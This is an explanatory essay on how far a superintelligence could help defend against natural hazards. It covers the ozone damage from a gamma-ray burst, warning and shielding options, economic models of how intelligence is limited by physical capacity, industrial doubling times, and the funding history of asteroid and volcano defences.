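A gamma-ray burst would strike the Earth for about ten seconds, whereas a magnetic reversal would give engineers centuries to respond. People would live with the damage from the burst for the next ten years.

### Long bursts, short bursts and beams

Most long bursts, which last more than two seconds, come from very massive, fast-spinning stars whose cores run out of fuel and collapse. Short bursts, which last less than two seconds, probably come from mergers of two neutron stars, or of a neutron star and a black hole. Some bursts fit neither description. AAS Nova's *Could a White Dwarf–Black Hole Pair Explain the Longest Gamma-Ray Burst* (2026) describes GRB 250702B, the longest on record, which is hard to explain with a collapsing star. One team has modelled it as a white dwarf that loses some of its matter to a black hole about once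 an hour.

A gamma-ray burst emits its energy in narrow beams, probably two in opposite directions. *Astrophysical Ionizing Radiation and the Earth* (Melott and Thomas, 2011) estimates that only one in every 50 to 100 bursts points at the Earth.

Inside the beam, a typical long burst is as bright as if it released E = 5 × 10^45 joules equally in all directions. At a distance d, each square metre facing it receives E/(4πd²). For a burst 6,500 light years away, that is 100 kilojoules, as much as sunlight delivers above the atmosphere in 73 seconds. Unlike a photon of sunlight, each gamma-ray photon carries enough energy to break up many molecules of air.

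### How gamma rays destroy ozone

The atmosphere stops nearly all the gamma rays, mostly around 33 kilometres up, so they would not kill people on the ground. But they split nitrogen molecules, and the loose nitrogen atoms react with oxygen to form nitric oxide (NO). Two reactions then destroy ozone (O₃):

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

The nitric oxide comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single molecule can destroy ozone again and again.

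The Earth's cross-section is 1.3 × 10^14 square metres, so the burst would deliver 1.3 × 10^19 joules in all, about eight days of the world's energy supply. Atmospheric models use a yield of 1.25 molecules of nitrogen oxides for every 35 electronvolts absorbed, which gives roughly 140 million tonnes of nitric oxide. The ozone layer contains about 3.3 billion tonnes of ozone, or about 15 molecules for each new molecule of nitric oxide.

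In *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*, Thomas, Jackman and colleagues (2005) simulated a ten-second burst of 100 kilojoules per square metre over the equator in March. In the simulation, the world lost 35% of its ozone on average and up to 55% at some latitudes. The average loss stayed above 10% for more than five years.

Ozone absorbs about 90% of the Sun's UVB, the part of ultraviolet light that does most damage to DNA. If half the ozone disappeared, about three times as much UVB would reach the ground. Plankton would be especially at risk because they are transparent and must live near the surface to get light.

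In a longer paper, *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth*, Thomas, Melott and colleagues (2005) varied the season, latitude, length and strength of the burst. Spreading the same energy over anywhere from one to 1,000 seconds made no real difference. Latitude mattered a lot because little air crosses the equator in the stratosphere, so a burst over one pole would do most of its damage in that hemisphere. In the worst cases, DNA damage reached 16 times the normal global average, and experiments suggest that twice the average would kill many marine microorganisms.

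The side effects looked milder. Nitrogen dioxide is brown and would block a few per cent of visible light, mainly near the poles, which might cool the climate. Nitric acid would fall in the rain for several years, in amounts small enough to act mostly as fertiliser.

In the model, temperatures and winds do not respond to the lost ozone, although a test with air 10 °C colder changed the worst losses by only two or three percentage points. The model also leaves out high-energy cosmic rays, which could add around 30% to the energy that destroys ozone, but nobody knows how many of these particles a burst emits.

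### How often a dangerous burst hits the Earth

Melott and Thomas count a burst as dangerous if it destroys about 30% of the world's ozone. They estimate that around four such bursts hit the Earth every billion years, most of them short. *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (Piran and Jimenez, 2014) finds instead that long bursts are the main danger and short ones hardly matter.

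The disagreement is partly about how much energy makes a burst dangerous. Piran and Jimenez set the threshold at 100 kilojoules per square metre for both long and short bursts. Melott and Thomas set a lower one for short bursts, whose more energetic photons get deeper into the ozone layer. They put the dangerous distance for a short burst at about 650 light years, where it would deliver around 20 kilojoules per square metre. They also assume that short bursts are more common.

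Long bursts are rarer in the Milky Way than in many other galaxies. They seem to be more common in small galaxies whose stars contain little material heavier than helium, and most young stars in the Milky Way contain too much of it. Piran and Jimenez cut the rate to a tenth to allow for this. The table combines their estimates for long bursts with the ozone losses that Thomas and colleagues calculated.

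| Energy per square metre | Distance of a typical long burst | Average ozone loss | Chance of at least one in 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kJ | 21,000 light years | 16% | 95% |
| 100 kJ | 6,500 light years | 36% | 50% |
| 1,000 kJ | 2,000 light years | 65% (least certain) | 4% |

Piran and Jimenez give much higher ozone losses of 68, 91 and 98%. These figures seem to come from Thomas and colleagues' description of the air at an altitude of 32 kilometres, where the loss is unusually severe. For the whole ozone layer, ten times as much radiation only about doubles the loss.

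A burst may have caused the Ordovician mass extinction about 445 million years ago. Thomas and colleagues note that the animals that repopulated the seas came mainly from high latitudes, where a burst would do less DNA damage than near the equator. But an ice age that began at around the same time, which the brown haze might have helped to start, would also have harmed tropical species, so this pattern of survival could have arisen without a burst. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) calls the cause unproven and suggests that lunar soil may hold a record that could settle the question.

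Even a severe burst would probably leave many complex animals alive. Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz (2026), in *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability*, point out that water and soil block both gamma rays and ultraviolet light. Human ancestors lived in water until about 350 million years ago, and later spent a very long time as burrowing or nocturnal animals. They were therefore exposed for at most 200 million of the last 540 million years, and the expected number of dangerous bursts in that time is 0.35. Sade and colleagues conclude that bursts could hold back complex life only much closer to the centre of the galaxy. They repeat the 91% figure for ozone loss, so they probably overstate the danger to animals on land.

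### Why no signal can outrun the burst

Even a probe closer to the star could not give advance warning, because nothing travels faster than light. A probe 1,000 light years nearer would detect the burst 1,000 years before it reached Earth, but its radio message would arrive at the same time as the gamma rays.

A signal can arrive before the burst only if it leaves the star earlier. A collapsing core emits neutrinos and gravitational waves immediately, while the beam takes perhaps ten seconds to break out through the rest of the star. When astronomers detected a merger of two neutron stars in 2017, the gamma rays arrived 1.7 seconds after the gravitational waves.

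Neutrinos could also give some hours of warning, because a very massive star emits more and more of them as it burns silicon in its core during its last day or so. Existing detectors in Japan might pick up this increase from a star up to about 2,000 light years away. The number of neutrinos that reach us falls with the square of the distance, so covering 6,500 light years would take a detector about ten times as large. People could use those hours to get indoors, but not to protect the ozone layer.

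### Predicting when a star will collapse

To get more warning, astronomers have to study the star before it explodes. Ćirković and Vukotić (2016), in *Long-Term Prospects*, say that any defence requires knowing when the star will explode, how strongly, and in which directions. They see no obstacle in principle to predicting these things, and compare the problem to forecasting hurricanes.

A star's collapse is harder to predict than a hurricane. Forecasters can watch a hurricane from above, but a star's core lies beneath layers that respond slowly to changes inside. The final stages of burning pass so quickly that the surface may look much the same the day before the collapse as it did a thousand years earlier. A superintelligence could build far better models of stars, but it would still need measurements of the core, and only neutrinos carry information directly from there.

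WR 104 is a well-studied candidate, but its threat to Earth is still uncertain. It is a pair of massive stars several thousand light years away. One is a Wolf-Rayet star, which has lost its outer hydrogen and is near the end of its life. Dust from the pair forms a spiral that we appear to see face-on. *The prototype colliding-wind pinwheel WR 104* (2007) concluded that the axis of the orbit points within about 16 degrees of Earth. If the star spins around the same axis, a burst could be aimed almost straight at us. According to the paper, the Wolf-Rayet star should explode within several hundred thousand years, but it may not produce a gamma-ray burst.

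Later measurements have been reassuring. Spectra published in 2024 showed the two stars moving towards and away from us too fast for a face-on orbit, and implied a tilt of about 45 degrees. Keck Observatory's *Famed WR 104 “Pinwheel” Star Reveals Another Surprise (and Some Relief)* gives 30 or 40 degrees. Richardson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Can the dust eclipses in WR 104 provide constraints*, estimated the tilt from the system's brightness. The system tends to dim when the Wolf-Rayet star passes in front of its companion, and the length of the dimming depends on the tilt. They found a tilt of about 42 degrees, with a likely range of 27 to 55.

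The model assumes a round cloud around the star, although the dust is clumpy and forms a spiral, and there is only a partial explanation for why the spiral looks face-on. Still, two independent methods both give a well-tilted orbit, and a burst's beam is probably no more than about 12 degrees wide. The remaining doubt is whether the star's spin lines up with the orbit.

Astronomers know of several hundred Wolf-Rayet stars in the galaxy. *Anisotropic winds in Wolf-Rayet binary identify potential gamma-ray burst progenitor* (2018) proposes one such system, Apep, as another candidate. A superintelligence could help measure the stars' tilts and rule most of them out. If a star did point at Earth, the superintelligence might still be unable to say whether the star would collapse next year or in 100,000 years.

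### Finding merging neutron stars with LISA

Melott and Thomas cautioned that short bursts might come with little or no warning. LISA, a gravitational-wave detector that the European Space Agency plans to launch in the mid-2030s, could provide more. Its three spacecraft, millions of kilometres apart, will detect lower-frequency waves than detectors on the ground can.

Two neutron stars in orbit around each other lose energy to gravitational waves, so they spiral inwards and orbit faster. For two typical neutron stars on a circular orbit, the time left before they merge is about

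t ≈ 3,200 years × (f / 0.01 Hz)^(−8/3),

where f is the frequency of the waves. They have 3,200 years left at 0.01 hertz, 43 years at 0.05 hertz and 7 years at 0.1 hertz. Any pair this close to merging within a few thousand light years would be an extremely strong source for LISA. By tracking how fast the frequency rises, astronomers could calculate the date of the merger far ahead.

The waves also reveal the tilt of the orbit, and the beams should point roughly along the orbit's axis. But the tilt is hardest to measure in the dangerous case, when the orbit is nearly face-on and a beam could hit Earth.

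At Melott and Thomas's rate, the chance of a dangerous short burst in the next 3,200 years is about one in 100,000. LISA will therefore almost certainly find no pair of compact objects that would produce one in that time. Finding none would rule out most nearby short bursts for thousands of years. For these bursts the limiting factor is materials, because the warning depends on having the right detector in space.

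### A shield the size of the Earth

Even if astronomers learned the date and direction of a burst a century ahead, they would have too little time to stop it at a star 6,500 light years away. A spacecraft moving at nearly the speed of light would take about 6,500 years to get there. Ćirković and Vukotić consider stopping a burst at its source, for example by removing matter from the star so that it lives longer, but they prefer a shield in the outer solar system, made of a swarm of ice particles that electric and magnetic fields hold in place.

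Gamma rays weaken exponentially as they pass through matter. After a thickness x, the share that remains is e^(−μx), where μ depends on the material and the photon energy. For ice and photons of one million electronvolts, μ is 0.071 per centimetre, so stopping 90% of them takes 32 centimetres of ice, or about 300 kilograms per square metre. Three centimetres of lead would stop the same share but have nearly the same mass. At these energies, the share of photons a shield stops depends mainly on how many electrons are in their path, so a superintelligence could not invent a much lighter material.

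Covering the Earth's whole cross-section of 1.3 × 10^14 square metres, at 300 kilograms per square metre, would take about 4 × 10^16 kilograms, nearly four times the mass of Phobos, the larger moon of Mars. Launching it from Earth at the 2025 rate would take 12 billion years. Using ice already in space would avoid the launches, but engineers would have to break up an icy body about 42 kilometres across. People mine, quarry, pump and harvest roughly 10^14 kilograms of material a year, so the ice would equal 400 years of that output. Changing its speed by one kilometre per second would take at least 2 × 10^22 joules, or over 30 years of the world's energy supply.

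The Earth would also move out of the shield's shadow. Ćirković and Vukotić suggest a shield twice as wide as the Earth, which would need four times the mass. If it drifted past at 30 kilometres per second relative to the Earth, it would cover the whole planet for only seven minutes. To stay in line for longer, it would have to follow the Earth's motion round the Sun. Even the smaller shield would then need a constant force equal to the thrust of about seven million Saturn V Moon rockets. A shield close to Earth would need much less force, but sunlight would evaporate the ice, so engineers would have to use rock.

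A shield would also reduce ozone loss by a smaller proportion than it reduced the radiation. Blocking 90% of a burst of 100 kilojoules per square metre would lower the average ozone loss from 36% to 16%. Blocking 99% would take twice as much material as blocking 90%.

Ćirković and Vukotić think a civilisation only moderately more advanced than ours could build such a swarm, but they give no design for holding it together or steering it. The shield is physically possible. Materials are the limiting factor, unless the warning is too short to build anything.

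### Replacing the lost ozone

People could instead try to repair the ozone layer after the burst. A 35% loss is a little over a billion tonnes of ozone. Industrial generators use roughly 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so replacing the loss would take 10,000 terawatt-hours, about a third of the world's yearly electricity. Getting the ozone to the stratosphere would be harder. The world's aircraft carry something like 60 million tonnes of freight a year, to less than half the necessary height. Generators on balloons could make ozone from the surrounding air, but nobody has built a fleet of them.

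The more basic problem is that the nitrogen oxides left by the burst would destroy new ozone too, whether it came from sunlight or from a factory. Sunlight makes very roughly 300 million tonnes of ozone a day, enough to replace the loss within days if nothing destroyed it. Thomas and colleagues found that full recovery takes 10 to 12 years because the air containing the nitrogen oxides sinks out of the stratosphere so slowly.

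Placing the ozone lower, below about 20 kilometres, might help. The second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, and there are few at that height, so the ozone would last longer. People would still have to keep adding more as the air carried it away.

Removing the nitrogen oxides would deal with the cause, but filtering them out looks hopeless because each tonne of stratospheric air would contain only about a third of a gram of them. It might be easier to convert them chemically into something less harmful. After the 1991 Pinatubo eruption, scientists measured less nitrogen dioxide in the stratosphere because sulphate droplets helped turn it into nitric acid, which does less harm to ozone. It is unclear whether this would work with around 30 times the normal amount of nitrogen oxides, or whether the droplets would set off other reactions that destroy ozone. A superintelligence could be very useful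 for finding a method that works, since such a method might require far less material than a billion tonnes of ozone.

### Living under stronger ultraviolet light

Protecting people is much easier than protecting the ozone layer. Ordinary window glass blocks nearly all UVB, and clothes, hats and sunglasses block most of it. People could work outdoors early and late in the day, and farmers could keep animals in barns or in the shade. Most of these measures would need no warning.

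Food is the main concern, although the outlook is better than after a large eruption because most sunlight and warmth would remain. Glass or UV-blocking plastic would protect crops, but greenhouses now cover only about a thousandth of the world's cropland. They could protect vegetables and seed crops, while most grain would have to grow in the open. Food stocks could make up for some poor harvests. If one hemisphere lost much less ozone than the other, its farmers could export food to the other.

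Nobody could cover the oceans to shield the plankton, which carry out about half of the world's photosynthesis. If large numbers of plankton died, fisheries might collapse for years. Fish provide only a small share of the world's calories, but some coastal countries depend on them for protein.

Varieties of the same crop differ in how well they tolerate UVB, so farmers could switch to the most tolerant ones. A superintelligence might identify or design a tolerant wheat within weeks, but farmers would still have to multiply the seed. Sowing the world's wheat fields takes about 33 million tonnes of seed, and each tonne sown yields around 23 tonnes. Starting from one tonne, producing enough seed would take six growing seasons, or three years with two seasons a year. By then, much of the worst period would be over. Breeders can already test varieties under ultraviolet lamps, and a reserve of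 1,000 tonnes of tolerant seed would cut the wait to two years.

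## Can intelligence overcome shortages of energy, materials and time?

A superintelligence might design machines that build more machines. Industry could then grow quickly, as wheat seed does when each harvest supplies the seed for the next. Shortages of rockets, deep wells and superconducting tape would be temporary, so present shortages would be weak evidence of what such a system could eventually do.

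Economists who doubt this usually start from a model in which intelligence is of limited use without physical capacity.

### A model with a ceiling

Let I stand for intelligence and P for physical capacity, meaning machines, materials and energy. A standard formula for the output Y is

Y = [aI^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where a is the weight given to intelligence and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ).

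With a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and P = 1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2I/(I + 1). Output is 1 when I is 1, 1.82 when I is 10 and 1.98 when I is 100. Even infinite intelligence would only raise output to 2. This ceiling is proportional to P, so twice as many machines would raise it to 4.

The ceiling also depends enormously on the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Output with infinite intelligence (a = 0.5, P = 1) |
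|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 16 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No limit |

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses this kind of model to study how AI will affect wages. It divides the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs people or machines on site. If the elasticity is below 1, output levels off no matter how fast AI improves. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* compares this to a baseball player, whose arm would move no faster with an infinitely smart brain.

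Nobody has measured the elasticity between the two sectors. Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.6, the middle of the range that other economists have found for capital and labour in American manufacturing. The comparison is loose because factory workers do physical as well as mental work. Those estimates also come from fairly modest differences in how much labour and machinery firms use, so they may not apply to a thousandfold increase in intelligence. An elasticity of 0.9 instead of 0.6 would raise the ceiling from 2.8 to 512.

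Their other evidence for a ceiling is indirect. Research productivity has been falling by 8 to 10% a year, and computers and the internet never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. These findings are consistent with a ceiling, but research may also have become less productive because the easy discoveries are gone, and the chatbots in the Danish study were far weaker than today's models.

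### What Jones's model implies for research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a similar formula to scientific progress. Research consists of many tasks, and a parameter θ, which plays the same role as ρ, determines how much the slow tasks hold back the rest. His earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor found a negative θ in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, with a median of about −1. That study compared teams of different people, so applying its result to machines requires a further assumption.

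Suppose θ is −1 and AI becomes infinitely good at some research tasks. In the model, progress then speeds up by a factor of 1/r², where r is the share of today's research spending that goes to all the other tasks.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending left, r | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials now do | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything that machines and materials now do | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
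| The same, plus a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| The same, plus 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The number of tasks that AI can take over therefore matters more than how well it does them. The last row is optimistic for experimental science because it also implies that every telescope and particle accelerator is infinitely productive. If AI did all the human work perfectly but the equipment, which now takes a sixth of the budget, became no more productive, the same rule would give a factor of 36.

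That would still fit roughly three and a half centuries of research into a decade. The acceleration would apply to knowledge and designs, but someone would have to build what the researchers had designed.

### Where AI already speeds up work

Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking. His prediction has held up in mathematics, where AI models have started to settle famous open problems. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program in minutes, so an AI can test a huge number of attempts in a day without waiting for anyone to build anything.

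Experimental work gains less from greater intelligence. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made one step of drug design vastly faster, but drug developers still have to test their compounds in cells, animals and people, so the whole process has sped up much less.

Physical construction is slower still. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, which is close to the fastest anyone has achieved. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Production of robotic arms, the most established kind of industrial robot, has recently been doubling only about every eight years.

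Better software does not remove this delay. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* gives Waymo as an example. The company's self-driving technology basically works, but building a fleet that could replace most taxis will take years.

### Letting physical capacity grow

The ceiling of 2 in the first example holds only while P stays at 1. If a superintelligence doubled P every year, output would double every year too. The main benefit of intelligence would then be faster growth in P.

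Kording and Marinescu treat physical capacity as almost fixed because it has grown so slowly. Capital in the United States has grown by 3.4% a year since 1987, doubling about every 21 years. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, while the price of a given AI task now halves about every six months.

A reader of Kording's article objected that robots may be held back mainly by poor intelligence, in which case better AI would speed up physical work too. There is some support for this. Denain and Rivière mention that good software already lets robots with simple grippers do precise work, and that most robot parts, including cameras and batteries, are plentiful. The main exception is the precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement. Current gearbox production would supply only about 500,000 humanoid robots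 a year, although the world made 16,000 in 2025.

*The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, describes three stages of growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through headsets, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. The tenfold figure comes from multiplying rough guesses about the gains from better workers, better-run firms and more people doing manual work, so it deserves little weight. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and Forethought estimates that the robots and factories could then copy themselves about once a year. The third stage has doubling times of days or weeks and relies on nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines that nobody has yet built would make almost any structure.

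Damon Binder made the most detailed estimate for the second stage in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables that record what 398 industries buy from one another. He assumed that robots and computers replace every worker, that technology otherwise stays the same, and that factories run around the clock, as they might in wartime. He calculated how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if all its output went back into growth. After allowing for construction delays and costlier mining, he found a doubling time of 1.2 years, or about 2.2 years if people consumed part of the output, as economists would normally expect.

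Binder's result is consistent with the formula that has a ceiling. He points out that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that machines will not replace all human labour. The two sides' growth forecasts differ because they disagree about whether that replacement will happen.

Binder estimates that energy production would take four to five years to double after full automation, and only two or three more to double again. The first doubling would be slower because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. Full automation would also require robots. Denain and Rivière think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate assumes that ordinary engineers are in charge and that robots don't yet help to build robots. A superintelligence might do better, but 5 to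 10 million a year is small compared with the world's workforce of over three billion.

### What slows the doubling

Construction time matters because a half-finished factory produces nothing. In Binder's model, if the materials in new buildings sat idle for an average of two years, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17. Some commenters thought advanced computer chips would be the real obstacle, since chip factories are extremely complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips would make up only a small part of the machinery, but he had not examined them in detail.

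Poorer ore is a minor problem at first. Mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two to three times as much equipment per tonne of metal, which would hardly change the growth rate. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of machines and buildings with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries instead would take about a year and a half to double.

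Solar power is slower because of its energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days, and an economy that depends on such panels cannot keep growing faster than they can produce the energy to make new ones. In Binder's tables, present solar technology has a payback time of 1.6 years, including all its supply chains.

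Binder also designed a system to grow as fast as possible. Its panels are sheets of plastic film that weigh about 100 grams per square metre and last only a year. The system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After he added the factories and basic delays, his various designs could double the energy supply every 9 to 23 days at best. Those figures cover only energy, and other industries might well grow more slowly. The plastic-film design is untested, and one of its battery catalysts has to last a year but has survived only a few hundred hours in experiments.

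Rapid growth in energy use would soon reach the limit of what solar panels on Earth could supply. Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with panels would supply 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times what people use now, or a little over eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the limit for solar power on Earth at around 3,000 times present use, but that would take almost half the sunlight the planet absorbs. Neither figure leaves room for farms or forests. Solar power in space could provide about a billion times more.

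Nuclear fission and fusion would need far less land, but they add new heat to the planet. At 100 times present energy use, which is less than seven doublings away, the extra heat would average 3.7 watts per square metre, about the same warming effect as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Thinking also produces heat, and *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that this heat rises in strict proportion to the scale and speed of computation.

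These limits apply to the whole economy, while most defences against natural hazards depend on one small industry. A thousand times as many rocket launches as in 2025 would use well under 1% of the world's yearly energy supply. Small industries can also grow faster than the economy by taking workers and materials from the rest of it. According to Denain and Rivière, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. At that rate, production would increase a thousandfold in under seven years. The wartime growth required a government with the power to redirect whole industries.

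### Ten doublings or seventeen

To multiply capacity by N, an industry has to double log₂(N) times.

| Required multiple of present capacity | Doublings | Doubling every year | Doubling every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 100 years |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 17 years | 166 years |

A slow first doubling of the kind Binder expects would add about three years to the faster column.

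A project that needs a fixed total of some material, rather than a yearly supply, can be finished sooner than the present production rate implies if output grows. When output doubles every T years, total production after t years equals (T/ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1) years of today's output. The superconductor for an artificial magnetic field would take 1.6 million years to make at the present rate, but only about 20 years if production doubled every year, or about 170 if it doubled every ten. Since a geomagnetic reversal takes centuries, even the slower growth would probably be fast enough.

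For other hazards the delay could be fatal. The table shows how much warning people would need to deflect a ten-kilometre asteroid with impactors but no nuclear devices. In this scenario, launches start at the 2025 rate, and each impactor leaves as soon as it is ready, flies for two years and gives the push assumed earlier. Its effect is proportional to its mass and to the number of years between its strike and the date the asteroid would hit Earth. The last column gives the time people would need to drill into 1,000 cubic kilometres of magma and freeze it, if they began at the oil and gas industry's present drilling rate, stopped drilling at the best moment and then waited for the magma to freeze.

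| Growth in capacity | Warning needed for the asteroid | Time to drill and freeze the magma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 years | 50 years |
| Doubles every ten years | 39 years | 34 years |
| Doubles every year | 12 years | 10 years |
| Doubles every month | 3.4 years | 1.4 years |

Fast growth makes a very large difference in both cases, but two of the 3.4 years in the bottom row are flight time, which more factories would not shorten.

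### What growth cannot change

The magma column does not account for the danger of cooling too quickly. Growth in capacity does not make heat move through rock faster, so cooling the magma sooner requires wells that are closer together. If capacity doubles every year, the fastest plan is to drill for about eight years, until the wells are roughly seven metres apart, and then wait less than two years for the magma to freeze. All the steam from the magma would have to escape in that time. More drills would not make this release safe, and could trigger the eruption that the drilling was meant to prevent.

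Growth also does little to improve forecasts of chaotic systems. Suppose that forecast errors double every two days and that random measurement errors shrink with the square root of the number of instruments. Each doubling of the number of instruments then extends the forecast by only one day, so a thousand times as many instruments would add about ten days. For supervolcanoes, even that gain would require scientists to know which signs to look for, and no number of seismometers can record a supereruption until one happens.

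No amount of industry can make news of a gamma-ray burst arrive before its radiation. But industry could make warning less important by building some protection in advance. Ten doublings of today's greenhouse area would be enough to cover all the world's cropland and shield it from ultraviolet light whenever a burst arrived. A civilisation that rich might choose to build the greenhouses as a precaution.

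The same is true of asteroids and comets. If rocket production had already doubled every year for ten years when astronomers found the ten-kilometre asteroid, the warning time needed would fall from 12 years to about 3.6 years. A superintelligence that started expanding industry only after the discovery would have to spend most of the available time building factories.

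## Why are known defences not already in place?

Some defences need no industrial growth. For about twenty years, astronomers have had a design for a telescope to find most of the remaining dangerous asteroids. Volcanologists could put seismometers on far more volcanoes, and governments could store food. These defences mostly lack money, agreement and attention, which more intelligence might not supply.

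### The search for kilometre-sized asteroids

In 1998 NASA took on a goal from Congress to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across within ten years. It met the goal about two years late. NASA spent only around $4 million a year on the search, or roughly $50 million in all.

NASA spent far less than people had expected. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, cited a plan for six new telescopes that would find over 95% of these asteroids within 30 years for $300 million. Astronomers instead mostly used smaller, existing telescopes, including some the US Air Force had developed to track satellites, so NASA's spending leaves out part of the cost.

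The search for kilometre-sized asteroids didn't take exceptional intelligence. Asteroids that large are bright, and electronic cameras and ordinary software were good enough to find them. A well-measured orbit usually stays predictable for decades, so most of the asteroids only had to be found once. One country could do most of the work without permission from others, and the yearly cost was too small to cause much opposition. None of the kilometre-sized asteroids found so far is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

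### How NEO Surveyor lost years

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres wide by 2020. Asteroids that small are much fainter than larger ones, so the search needed better telescopes, but Congress set no money aside for them. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), surveys were only halfway to the goal by April 2025.

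The infrared telescope now called NEO Surveyor dates from about 2006. Its team entered it in NASA's Discovery competition as NEOCam in 2014, according to UCLA's *History and Status* (2024). NASA chose other missions and gave NEOCam one more year of funding (*No Launch for NASA's NEOCam Worries Asteroid Hunters*). Discovery missions compete on scientific value, which probably put a telescope meant for public safety at a disadvantage. NEOCam had to compete until 2019, when NASA made it a planetary defence mission.

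NASA approved the preliminary design phase in June 2021, six months after the deadline for completing the whole search. The National Space Society reports that NASA cut the project's funding by more than 30% the following spring. The Inspector General found that the funding shortage raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028. The extra $600 million would have paid for NASA's regular asteroid search programme for about 15 years.

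The project has done better since. Congress gave it $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million to keep the launch on schedule, as AGU (2026) reports. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports support from both parties and a planned launch several months ahead of the 2028 commitment.

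Hardly anyone seems to have opposed the telescope. In a poll that the Inspector General cites, six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA. But the telescope was never urgent. An asteroid over 140 metres hits the Earth about once in 10,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a two-year delay is about 1 in 5,000. An official who postpones the telescope to pay for something else will almost certainly never be held accountable for the delay.

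### What governments spend

NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defence in its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), 88% of it for the NEO Surveyor telescope. The agency expected the total to fall to $81 million in 2028, when the telescope should be in space.

The US Geological Survey runs the main American volcano programme, which has a budget of $37.5 million for 2026. The Department of the Interior (2026) has proposed cutting that budget to $29.5 million in 2027, with $2 million less for early warning and about $6 million less for assessing which areas are in danger.

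| Programme | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| NASA planetary defence, 2026 request | $304 million |
| NASA's regular asteroid search programme, 2025 | $41 million |
| US volcano monitoring and research, 2026 | $37.5 million |
| Research on food for years of weak sunlight, worldwide | Probably a few million dollars at most |

The last row is a guess because the work is scattered among a few small groups and most of the money comes from donors. Rivers and colleagues estimate a one-off cost of $30 million to $300 million for research and pilot plants, which is at most about one year of NASA's planetary defence budget.

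Excluding the new telescope, the asteroid and volcano budgets are about the same size. But the American asteroid search protects every country, because an asteroid that threatens Indonesia is visible from Arizona. American volcano monitoring mainly protects Americans and aircraft, because monitoring Indonesian volcanoes requires someone to install and maintain seismometers on them.

### The case for preparing for huge eruptions

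The volcanologists Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022) that governments were neglecting the larger of the two dangers. They focused on magnitude 7 eruptions, which eject at least 10^14 kilograms of material, a tenth of the threshold for a supervolcanic eruption. Ice cores suggest that magnitude 7 eruptions happen about once every 625 years, or a roughly one-in-six chance per century.

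According to the University of Cambridge, Mani thinks a magnitude 7 eruption would affect the climate similarly to the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, but is hundreds of times more likely. The difference in frequency is about right, since asteroids that size hit once every 100,000 to a million years. The comparison of effects is more doubtful, because Tambora, the last magnitude 7 eruption, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and caused famines, whereas Sagan and Ostro expected the impact of a 1.5-kilometre asteroid to kill more than a billion.

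The argument holds even if the eruptions are much less deadly. Sagan and Ostro divided 1.5 billion deaths by 500,000 years and got an average of 3,000 deaths a year. Surveys have now found about 95% of the large asteroids, so the undiscovered ones account for perhaps 150 deaths a year. An eruption every 625 years would match those 150 deaths a year if it killed about 94,000 people, slightly fewer than Tambora killed nearby. Asteroids look less dangerous than volcanoes partly because astronomers got the money to search for them.

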